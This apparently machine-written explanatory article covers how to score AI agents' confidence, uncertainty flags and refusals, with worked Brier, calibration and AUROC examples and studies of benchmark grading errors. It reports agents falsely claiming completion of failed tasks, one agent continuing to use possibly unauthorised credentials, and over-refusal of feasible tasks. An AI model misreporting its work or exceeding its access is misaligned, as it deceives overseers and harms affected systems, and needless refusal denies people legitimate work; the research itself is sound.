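# Trust scoring for AI agents: measuring confidence, uncertainty flags and refusals

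## What a trust score for an AI agent measures

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on an environment such as a code repository, a web browser or a company's order system. A trust score for an agent is a number, or a set of numbers, summarising how far people can rely on the agent's signals about its own work: whether its stated confidence matches its results, whether it raises doubts in time, and whether it declines tasks it cannot complete. This is separate from skill at the tasks, so an agent that completes half its jobs and correctly identifies beforehand which ones it will fail can earn a better trust score than one that completes 80% and reports success on all of them.

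Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a fault in its billing software. The agent may fix the fault and report success, or it may report success with a patch that leaves the fault in place. It may also stop partway to ask which of two contradictory rounding rules the company wants, or decline the job because it cannot access the database where the fault arises. When the work ends, the supervisor cannot tell the good repair from the bad one, since both come with the same report. The difference becomes clear when somebody reviews the patch or customers open their bills. The question about rounding takes a few minutes to answer and reaches the supervisor before the agent has built anything on a guess. A refusal can come even earlier if the agent checks its access before starting, though the supervisor then has to find out whether the agent really could not do the job.

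An agent's reports of success can be wrong very often when its environment does not work as expected. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on tasks that the researchers had deliberately disturbed. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every disturbed run complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, received a forged success message and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. These conditions are harsher than ordinary work, so the percentages will not apply there. Still, in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) confirmed false claims of completion from all five agent set-ups they examined on 108 benchmark tasks.

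A supervisor who wants more than the bare report can ask for a confidence estimate, which is a probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent will complete or has completed the task. For a finished coding run, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) writes it as

ĉ ≈ P(y = 1 | τ)

where τ is the whole record of what the agent wrote and what came back at each step, and y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent can also give an estimate partway through, or before it starts. Most research has looked at estimates that follow the answer, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, argue that where failure is costly the advance estimate is crucial, because it bears on whether to begin at all.

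The agent can give its other signals without a number. A flag is a question, warning or similar signal that something is uncertain. Escalation means handing a decision or task to a human or a stronger system. An agent declines when it stops and reports that it will not complete the task. The question about rounding rules is both a flag and an escalation, because it hands the choice to the company. A remark in the final report that one test looked unreliable would be only a flag.

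### Trust, trustworthiness and the score

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats trust as a psychological state of the user, a willingness to delegate and accept the risk, and distinguishes it from trustworthiness, which consists of properties of the system such as competence and reliability. An agent's record is the evidence of those properties. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that people may rely on a system that does not deserve their trust, or avoid a sound one because its behaviour is opaque to them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A fuller understanding of the machine might prevent such errors, but *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review, observes that trust guides people's reliance where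 complexity makes complete understanding impractical. A supervisor responsible for hundreds of agent runs is in that position.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for studying trust while people use an AI system, puts the relation as a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

Here H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is above a chosen threshold and under-trusts it if Δ is below minus that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a supervisor whose trust is 0.9 over-trusts an agent whose trustworthiness is 0.6, because the difference is 0.3. A trust score can supply part of M. It measures a portion of the agent's record, on particular tasks and with sampling error, so it can be inaccurate, just as the supervisor's judgment can.

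Research on automation uses a stricter standard than a small gap between trust and trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Somebody who gives every agent a score of 0.9 will be right about the agent that deserves 0.9, but only by luck. Researchers typically test whether trustworthiness causes trust by changing how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much its users then rely on it.

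The phrase "trust score" has no standard definition, and scores with similar names measure quite different things. *AgentAudit* (2026) computes a Composite Trust Score from ten components, including memory and security. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, define trust as nothing happening that the user did not agree to. Sediqin and colleagues ask whether a recorded benchmark score can be believed. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has an evaluator judge from the log how much a user would trust the agent, which is closer to measuring trust than trustworthiness. An agent that runs errands could meet Olieslagers and colleagues' definition by never exceeding its permissions, yet give no useful indication of which errands it will fail. A score restricted to confidence, doubts and refusals leaves out security, so an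 agent that leaks passwords could still score well.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent that can tell it is likely to fail may not say so or stop, so confidence, flags and refusals may not all reflect one ability. Psychologists had reason to suspect this about people well before anyone tested it on machines. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, and it can start, continue or end an action. Nelson and Narens held that monitoring and control are logically independent, even if they often go together in practice. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, use the same two terms in their survey of language models, though they find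 no agreed definition of metacognition, the general word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.

An experiment that Nelson and Narens recount shows why it is hard to test monitoring and control separately. Experimenters told college students to study each item until they were sure of recalling 100% of them, and the students later recalled 49%. It is impossible to tell from the recall score alone whether they felt sure too early, a fault of monitoring, or stopped studying before they felt sure, a fault of control.

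Researchers can measure a language model's estimate of its success separately from its decision to act, and they have found faults in both. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, selected so that each model could complete about half. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their control was more or less sound. Their decisions were still poor because the estimates were too high, which is a fault in monitoring.

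Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found the opposite pattern in an agent given 64 command-line tasks. Each task contained a blocker the agent could not resolve alone: a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement, or an environment fault. The agent identified the blocker in 54 tasks but responded properly in 26. Strict marking accounts for some of that gap. To get credit, the agent itself had to stop, fabricate nothing and give the correct reason, without its harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model) writing the refusal. Even so, the agent often had the relevant fact but did not act accordingly. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident outside the laboratory tests, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's investigation describes an agent that acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed credentials might be unauthorised,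 but the activity continued.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models test questions and, after each answer, asked the model to keep or withdraw it. A model that monitors its own accuracy and acts accordingly should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Eight models did so by a clear margin, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Five models kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Cacioli reads keeping nearly everything as consistent with monitoring accuracy without acting on it, but a model that doesn't monitor its accuracy would behave the same way. The grouping is also sensitive to the cutoffs, since moving them by five percentage points reclassifies about half of the models.

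An agent can have an accurate confidence estimate that it never reports, or it can report doubt and carry on anyway, so an evaluator who has tested one ability cannot assume the others. If the agent has good estimates but ignores them, the people running it can ask for its estimate at intervals and halt the work when it falls below a limit. This won't help much if the estimates are bad. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) takes this approach with question-answering models, on the principle that monitoring is useful only when it is used to control what the model does.

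### Tasks nobody could do, and tasks this agent cannot do

An agent should decline two kinds of task, which evaluators need to distinguish. An infeasible task is one that nobody could properly complete with the information and tools provided. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An out-of-competence task can be completed, but not reliably by this agent. The billing repair is infeasible if the company has lost the only copy of the data needed to do it. It is out of competence if a good engineer with the same access would manage it but the agent usually doesn't.

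Chen and colleagues write feasibility as f(τ), since it depends only on the task τ. (In the confidence formula above, τ is the record of a run.) They write actual success as c(τ, M, H), since it also depends on the model M and the harness H. An evaluator can therefore establish once, by construction, whether a task is infeasible and reuse the result for every later agent. A list of out-of-competence tasks applies to only one agent and becomes outdated when the model or even the prompt changes. To compile it, someone has to run the agent on each task several times and count its successes.

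The supervisor also needs to respond differently in each case. An infeasible task has to be changed, for example by supplying a missing file or choosing between two conflicting requirements, and passing it to a stronger agent wastes money. A task outside the agent's competence needs a different worker. Declining a task the agent could have completed is over-refusal, and a score that rewards every refusal would encourage it.

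### From rejected classifications to long tasks

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea that a machine should sometimes withhold its answer to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, related the error rate to the rejection rate under the best possible rule. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of λ, then answering with a guess that has probability p of being right carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever p is below 1 − λ. When a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, for example, it should reject whenever p is below 0.8. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, name a human expert as the natural recipient of rejected cases. Robotics developed a related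 idea, machine self-confidence, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) builds from an autonomous system's assessments of its own knowledge and its ability to carry out tasks, in a form that people can understand. For language models, the starting point was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, without reference to a proposed answer. Larger models gave probabilities that matched their success rates well on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The trained predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the probabilities matched success rates poorly.

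Early work touched on both kinds of task that call for refusal, those outside an agent's competence and those that are infeasible. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model predicting its own success might only be judging how hard a question is for anyone. When they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This matters a lot for out-of-competence tasks, because general difficulty is a poor guide to one agent's particular weaknesses. A year later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a forerunner of the infeasible task by mixing 1,032 questions that have no definite answer with 2,337 answerable ones. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored about 75% at spotting the unanswerable questions, against 85% for two human volunteers,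 both on samples of 100.

Chow's rule assumes one input, one answer and one probability. An agent takes many actions in sequence, so high confidence in each step does not guarantee high confidence in the whole task. If a task takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of going right, and any mistake is fatal, the task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). But agents retry failed tool calls and change plans, so a mistake is often not fatal, and multiplying the probabilities then gives too low a figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats recoverability as the deciding property, since two runs may carry equal risk at a given step but differ in whether the agent can still recover.

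Tools add a further difficulty because an agent may find decisive evidence only partway through a task. Some of the blockers that Chen and colleagues planted became visible only after the agent read a file or database entry. It was reasonable for the agent to start such a task but not to continue after finding the blocker, so an estimate made before the start could not have been enough. Tools can also return false information, such as the forged message about the product return.

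Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo. A classifier changes nothing when it rejects an image, but a coding agent that declines at step 40 may already have deleted the old billing tables, and its refusal, however honest, is then of little use. Reactive oversight, in which people investigate a failure after it happens, is tolerable for mistakes that are easy to reverse. Proactive oversight uses warning signals to direct human attention before the failure, so it depends on the agent's signals being both accurate and early.

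*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats each step of a long task as a choice between trusting the next action, abstaining, and handing over to a human. After being trained to give better estimates in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task was harder. If this holds for real work, early warnings will be more useful for deciding which jobs an agent should take on than for catching a run as it starts to go wrong.

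## Scoring an agent's confidence against what happened

An evaluator scores an agent's confidence by collecting its estimates on a set of tasks, checking which tasks it completed, and comparing the two. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can mislead if the tasks are unlike the agent's real work, if the test of success is faulty, or if the evaluator combines results that should be kept separate.

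### Collecting estimates and outcomes

The tasks should resemble the agent's future work in kind and difficulty. An agent whose estimates average 0.78 is about right overall if it completes 78% of its tasks, but overconfident if the tasks are hard enough that it completes only half. The company with the faulty billing software could therefore draw its test tasks from past repair requests. Researchers often prefer harder tasks. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the harder problems in its coding and office-work benchmarks, because confidence estimates are more informative when the agent does not succeed nearly every time. Hard tasks suit a comparison of methods, but the agent's overconfidence on them is probably greater than the company would see on ordinary repairs.

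The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success before seeing the results. In τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, a run succeeds only if the agent leaves the database in exactly the state a correct solution would. For coding tasks, the usual criterion is passing automated tests, which can differ from what a deployer wants. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. An agent that gave each passing solution a 0.5 chance of success would be about right by the maintainers' standard but badly underconfident by the tests.

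One run per task yields a single success or failure, which is a poor estimate of the agent's chance of success on that task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times. Outcomes varied between runs even though they turned off random sampling in the models that allow it. Repeated runs also let an evaluator check whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds at a task than when it fails at the same task.

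A company should record an agent's confidence at the same points in every run. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates on 100 coding tasks before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and after the agent had produced a patch. A second agent built on the same model gave the estimates. Before the start, it could read the code but not run it, so that it would not judge the task by its own half-finished solution. Percentages are convenient for research on finished runs, but during live work nobody knows how many steps remain. A company would have to ask at fixed step counts or before particular actions, such as changing a database.

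The wording of the question should also stay fixed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished, with the whole conversation still in its context. Their prompt explained the scale in words (81 to 100 meant "very confident") and listed things to consider, such as errors during the run. They chose this simple method because users of commercial models usually cannot see the models' internal probabilities through standard interfaces.

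### Four measures on ten tasks

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of completing each of ten tasks. Its estimate is 0.9 for six of them, and it completes four of those. Its estimate is 0.6 for the other four, and it completes one. Its base rate, the share of tasks it completes, is 50%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Each success at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and each failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. At 0.6, the one success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36. The sum is 2.90, and dividing it by the 10 tasks gives a Brier score of 0.29. The two failures at 0.9 account for more than half of the sum.

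Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence. The evaluator sorts the estimates into bins, takes the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Bin b holds n_b tasks, with success rate ȳ_b and mean confidence c̄_b. In the example, the agent succeeds on 67% of the tasks in the 0.9 bin, a gap of 0.23, and on 25% of those in the 0.6 bin, a gap of 0.35. The bins hold 60% and 40% of the tasks, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average of the gaps, is 0.28. The agent's overconfidence, its mean confidence minus its overall success rate, is also 0.28 (0.78 minus 0.50), because its confidence is too high in both bins.

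ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose an agent reports 0.7 confidence on tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.9 on equally many tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time. A single bin covering both groups would show no error, although every estimate is off by 0.2. Equal-width bins also work poorly if nearly all estimates fall between 0.9 and 1, since most bins are then empty. King and colleagues use ten bins holding roughly equal numbers of estimates, which avoids empty bins but makes their figures hard to compare with those from equal-width bins.

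AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, the ability of the estimates to rank successes above failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (1 / (n₊ · n₋)) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The index i runs over the n₊ successes and j over the n₋ failures. The function h is 1 if cᵢ is larger than cⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are equal in 11, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 11 × ½) / 25, or 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

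Ties matter a lot because agents like the one in the example reuse a few round numbers. Rabanser and colleagues' formula counts only the pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. As printed, it would give this agent 0.48, slightly worse than chance. They describe the measure as equivalent to the area under the curve, which is true only if there are no ties or each tie counts half.

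A risk-coverage curve shows what happens if people act on the estimates. The evaluator picks a threshold θ and lets the agent handle only tasks with confidence of at least θ:

coverage(θ) = (number of tasks with cᵢ ≥ θ) / N

risk(θ) = (failures among those tasks) / (number of those tasks)

Lowering θ from 1 to 0 traces the curve. With a threshold of 0.8, the example agent handles six tasks, so coverage is 60% and risk is 33%. With a threshold of 0.5, it handles all ten at a risk of 50%. The higher threshold raises the success rate from 50% to 67%, but somebody else must do the other four tasks, one of which the agent would have completed. If the estimates arrive only after the work, the company can use the same curve to decide which results to accept without review. Some researchers plot the success rate instead of the risk and call the result an accuracy-coverage curve.

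Suppose a second agent says 0.5 on every task and also completes five of the ten. Its Brier score is 0.25, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.50. It beats the first agent on two of the three measures, but its estimates are useless for choosing what to review because they are all the same. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is knowing the average error rate, from discrimination, which is knowing which specific cases are errors. King and colleagues found the same problem in a real method that used a second model's token probabilities as confidence. The method looked well calibrated but ranked successes and failures almost at random.

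An evaluator can guard against this by comparing the agent's Brier score with p(1 − p), the score of a constant estimate equal to the base rate p. This benchmark is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but much lower when successes are rare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, records confidence at every step of a household simulation in which only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs. A constant estimate of 0.057 would have scored about 0.054, while the agent scored 0.250 before any training. The agent's estimates were far too high but roughly in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.740. Because the benchmark depends on the base rate, Brier scores from task sets with different base rates are not directly comparable.

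Missing estimates need a rule too. When a reply contained no readable number, Rabanser and colleagues substituted a value based on errors during the run, and Hathidara substituted 0.5. On one set of recorded household runs, the untrained agent's AUROC was 0.517 with substituted values and 0.610 on only the steps where it had given a number, so it makes sense to publish both figures and the share of missing replies. When a model declines to answer a question, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns a confidence of 0 for AUROC and excludes the refusal from ECE. Including refusals in ECE as failures at zero confidence would count each one as a perfectly calibrated estimate, so an agent could improve its ECE by refusing more.

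### Why honest reporting gives the best Brier score

A scoring rule is proper if an agent can expect no better score than the one it gets by reporting the true probability. Suppose the agent's real chance on a task is p and it reports c. It succeeds with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − c)², and fails with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of c². The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

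The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than p gives a worse expected score. This makes the Brier score strictly proper. An agent with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it says 0.7, 0.25 if it says 0.9, and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

Squaring the difference is essential because the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would reward exaggeration. The same agent would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1. The best report would always be 0 or 1 unless the chance was exactly 50%.

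ECE and AUROC lack this property. An agent that can predict exactly which tasks it will fail can still expect an ECE close to zero on a large set if it reports its base rate every time, so ECE gives it no reason to report those predictions. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so an agent that reports 0.02 and 0.01 where the example agent reports 0.9 and 0.6 has the same AUROC of 0.70. These gaps matter most when developers use a measure to select or train agents, because that reinforces whatever the measure rewards. Even under a proper measure, an agent that misjudges its own ability can report its honest estimate and still score badly.

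### Correcting the numbers without changing the order

If an agent's estimates are consistently wrong in the same way, an evaluator can correct them. In the example, the simplest correction changes every 0.9 to 0.67 and every 0.6 to 0.25, the observed success rates. ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score falls from 0.29 to about 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.70 and the risk-coverage curve keeps its shape, because the same six tasks still rank higher.

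The original Brier score of 0.29 consists of 0.25 for the unpredictability of a 50% base rate, minus 0.04 for separating the more promising tasks from the less promising ones, plus 0.08 for stating probabilities that didn't match the actual success rates. Recalibration improves the score by removing the 0.08. It cannot increase the 0.04, which depends on what information the agent had.

Real estimates take many values, so researchers usually fit a curve. Platt scaling fits one of the form

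c′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·c + b))

where c is the original estimate, c′ is the corrected one, and the evaluator chooses a and b to match past outcomes. Order is preserved whenever a is positive. Kaddour and colleagues used this to examine a prompt that told the estimating agent to look for bugs before judging a patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex the prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). Platt scaling of the original estimates brought ECE down to 0.01. For this model, then, the search for bugs added nothing that a correction could not supply more cheaply. The AUROC of the original estimates was only 0.58, and no correction that keeps their order could raise it.

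The correction makes the example agent look better on the ten tasks than it should, because the same results supplied both the new numbers and the test of them. An evaluator should fit the correction on one set of tasks and score it on another. The correction also depends on the agent and the work staying the same. King and colleagues point out that labelled runs are expensive to collect and can go out of date as agents, models and tools change.

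### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. If a faulty answer key marks a good run as a failure, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. Suppose that one of the two failures at 0.9 in the example was really a success. Correcting that one entry out of ten would improve the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21, the ECE from 0.28 to 0.18 and the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79.

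The airline tasks of τ-bench contained far more errors. Rabanser and colleagues restricted their main analysis to 26 of the 50 tasks because Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set mentions, among other faults, requests that were impossible to carry out because they referred to past dates. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent did better on measures of confidence on the cleaned set than on the full set, with the largest improvement in calibration. Bad grading therefore explained some of the overconfidence on the full set, but not all of it, since the agents remained overconfident on the clean tasks.

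Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the same 50 tasks and found faults in 25, many of which Cuadron and colleagues had already reported. In nine tasks, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%. To find the faults, Kirgis and colleagues first looked at tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. They then had language models read the logs without seeing the recorded result, and checked each task by hand. Other evaluators can use this method, though it will mostly find good runs marked as failures.

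The opposite error makes an agent look better. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and found 24 for which the correct solution makes no change to the database. On these tasks, an agent that did nothing would get the same grade as one that worked correctly, and if it claimed 0.9 confidence, it would be recorded as confident and right. Before any scoring, it is useful to grade both the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. *Veritas* reports that, in its set-up, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

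### How much ten or a hundred tasks can show

The ten-task example is too small to support firm conclusions. At the 95% level, four successes in six are consistent with a true success rate of about 22% to 96%, and one success in four with about 1% to 81%, so the agent's stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 could each be correct. The ten results together are somewhat stronger evidence against them, because if both were correct and the tasks independent, the agent would complete five or fewer tasks only about 3.5% of the time.

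Bins with few tasks also inflate ECE. With four tasks in a bin, the success rate can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so an agent that reports 0.6 confidence on all four will show a gap of at least 0.1 even if its true chance of success is 0.6. On a few dozen tasks, even a well-calibrated agent is therefore unlikely to get a low ECE, and a moderate ECE is weak evidence of poor calibration.

Even with 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) when made before the work and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) when made afterwards. The early estimates also scored higher for the two other models they tested, which is suggestive, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

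Those intervals come from bootstrapping. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. The evaluator repeats this many times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If each task has several runs, the evaluator should draw whole tasks with all their runs, because runs of one task share its difficulty. A hundred runs spread over 20 tasks usually contain less information than single runs of 100 tasks. Hathidara resamples whole tasks for live agents. For recorded runs, he resamples individual steps and warns that these intervals are too narrow because all steps of a run share one outcome.

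### What a single AUROC can mix together

An agent that reports confidence at every step produces many estimates per run, each labeled with the outcome of that run. Pooled AUROC compares every step of every successful run with every step of every failed run. Hathidara explains that a step from a successful run can have higher confidence than one from a failed run because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. He uses four versions of AUROC to separate these unrelated reasons.

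The between-task version replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent is more confident on tasks it tends to complete. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty. For each task s with both outcomes, the evaluator computes AUROC_s and then averages over the set M of such tasks:

AUROC_within = (1/|M|) Σ_{s in M} AUROC_s

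The depth-matched version compares confidences only from the same task at the same step number. It averages over every task and step at which at least one attempt that eventually succeeds and one that eventually fails are still running. With task and step held fixed, the score measures only how well the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Hathidara measured all four for a small untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 128 household tasks:

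| Version of AUROC | What can raise it | Value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Easy tasks, good attempts, position in the run | 0.740 (0.704–0.776) |
| Between-task | Easy tasks | 0.884 (0.820–0.937) |
| Within-task | Good attempts, position in the run | 0.651 (0.598–0.704) |
| Depth-matched within-task | Good attempts | 0.633 (0.565–0.715) |

The model's confidence was a good guide to which tasks it would complete, but only a modest guide to which attempts were good. Its pooled score would hide this difference. That score is also less impressive than it looks, because a step counter did better. Hathidara replaced each confidence with minus the step number, so that earlier steps ranked higher, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.817 without using any of the model's reports. This works because successful and failed runs differ in length. The counter also beat the model in the within-task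 version, by 0.750 to 0.651. In the depth-matched version, every comparison is a tie for the counter, so it always scores exactly 0.5, and the model's 0.633 cannot come from position.

Run length can also affect the score when an evaluator multiplies the confidences from all the steps to get one estimate for the run, because longer runs then get lower estimates almost automatically. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) checks for this by replacing the agent's confidences with random numbers and, separately, with 1 divided by the run's length. Any success at detecting failures that remains after the replacement comes from run length.

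Mixing matters even if there is only one estimate per run. Suppose the ten results in the example came from two tasks, with all six estimates of 0.9 on one and all four estimates of 0.6 on the other. The AUROC would still be 0.70, but the agent would have shown no ability to tell its good attempts from its bad ones, since it gave the same number to every attempt at a task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

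AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_same + (1 − λ) · AUROC_different

AUROC_same covers pairs of a success and a failure on the same task, AUROC_different covers pairs on different tasks, and λ is the share of pairs from the same task. Here 11 of the 25 pairs come from the same task and all are ties, for an AUROC of 0.50. Of the other 14 pairs, the success has the higher confidence in 12, for 0.86. Weighted by 0.44 and 0.56, these give 0.70. (Hathidara's between-task version keeps the same-task pairs as ties, so it would also be 0.70.)

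In practice the same-task share is often tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that about 99% of success-failure pairs in its reasoning data compared answers to different questions. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. Bulut found a larger gap on mathematics problems when he used a model's internal state, after only four tokens (word fragments) of an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, indistinguishable from chance, so the early signal almost entirely reflected which problem the model faced.

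Pooling several benchmarks causes the same kind of distortion. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a method can score well on a mixed set by giving higher confidence to the easier parts, and that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

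A high between-task score is enough for choosing which repairs to give the agent, even if the agent is only recognising easy work. To stop a repair that is going wrong, the company needs the depth-matched figure, which takes more data because it requires repeated runs of each task and only counts tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. In Hathidara's test, only 20 of the 128 tasks had both outcomes in the first three steps, and the within-task AUROC for those steps was 0.606, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval needs more tasks with mixed outcomes, and a few trial runs can help to find them.

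## How accurately agents predict their own success

A supervisor can ask an agent to estimate its chance of success before, during or after a task. An early estimate helps the supervisor decide whether to give the agent the task. A low estimate partway through is a reason to stop or inspect the run before it wastes money or does damage. An estimate after the work helps the supervisor decide which results someone should review.

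How high the estimate needs to be depends on what a failure costs. If a good repair to the billing software is worth V, a bad repair that goes live costs L, and the run itself costs k, then starting a run that nobody will review pays off on average when

p > (L + k) / (V + L)

where p is the agent's chance of success. With V at $500, L at $1,000 and k at $20, the threshold is 0.68. Partway through, k covers only the remaining steps, so a run that was not worth starting can be worth finishing. Once the patch exists, the supervisor can accept it or pay r for a review. If reviews reliably catch bad patches, Chow's rule applies with λ = r/L, so the supervisor should accept without one only when p is above 1 − r/L, which is 0.95 for a $50 review. These rules work only if the agent's estimate is close to p, and in most tests it has been much too high.

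### A hundred hard coding tasks

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates from all three points using three late-2025 models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running the same model made each estimate. It judged the finished patch under two prompts, a standard request for a review and the request to look for bugs first.

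| Model and success rate | Estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After, standard review | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug search | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After, standard review | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
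| | After, bug search | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After, standard review | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug search | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

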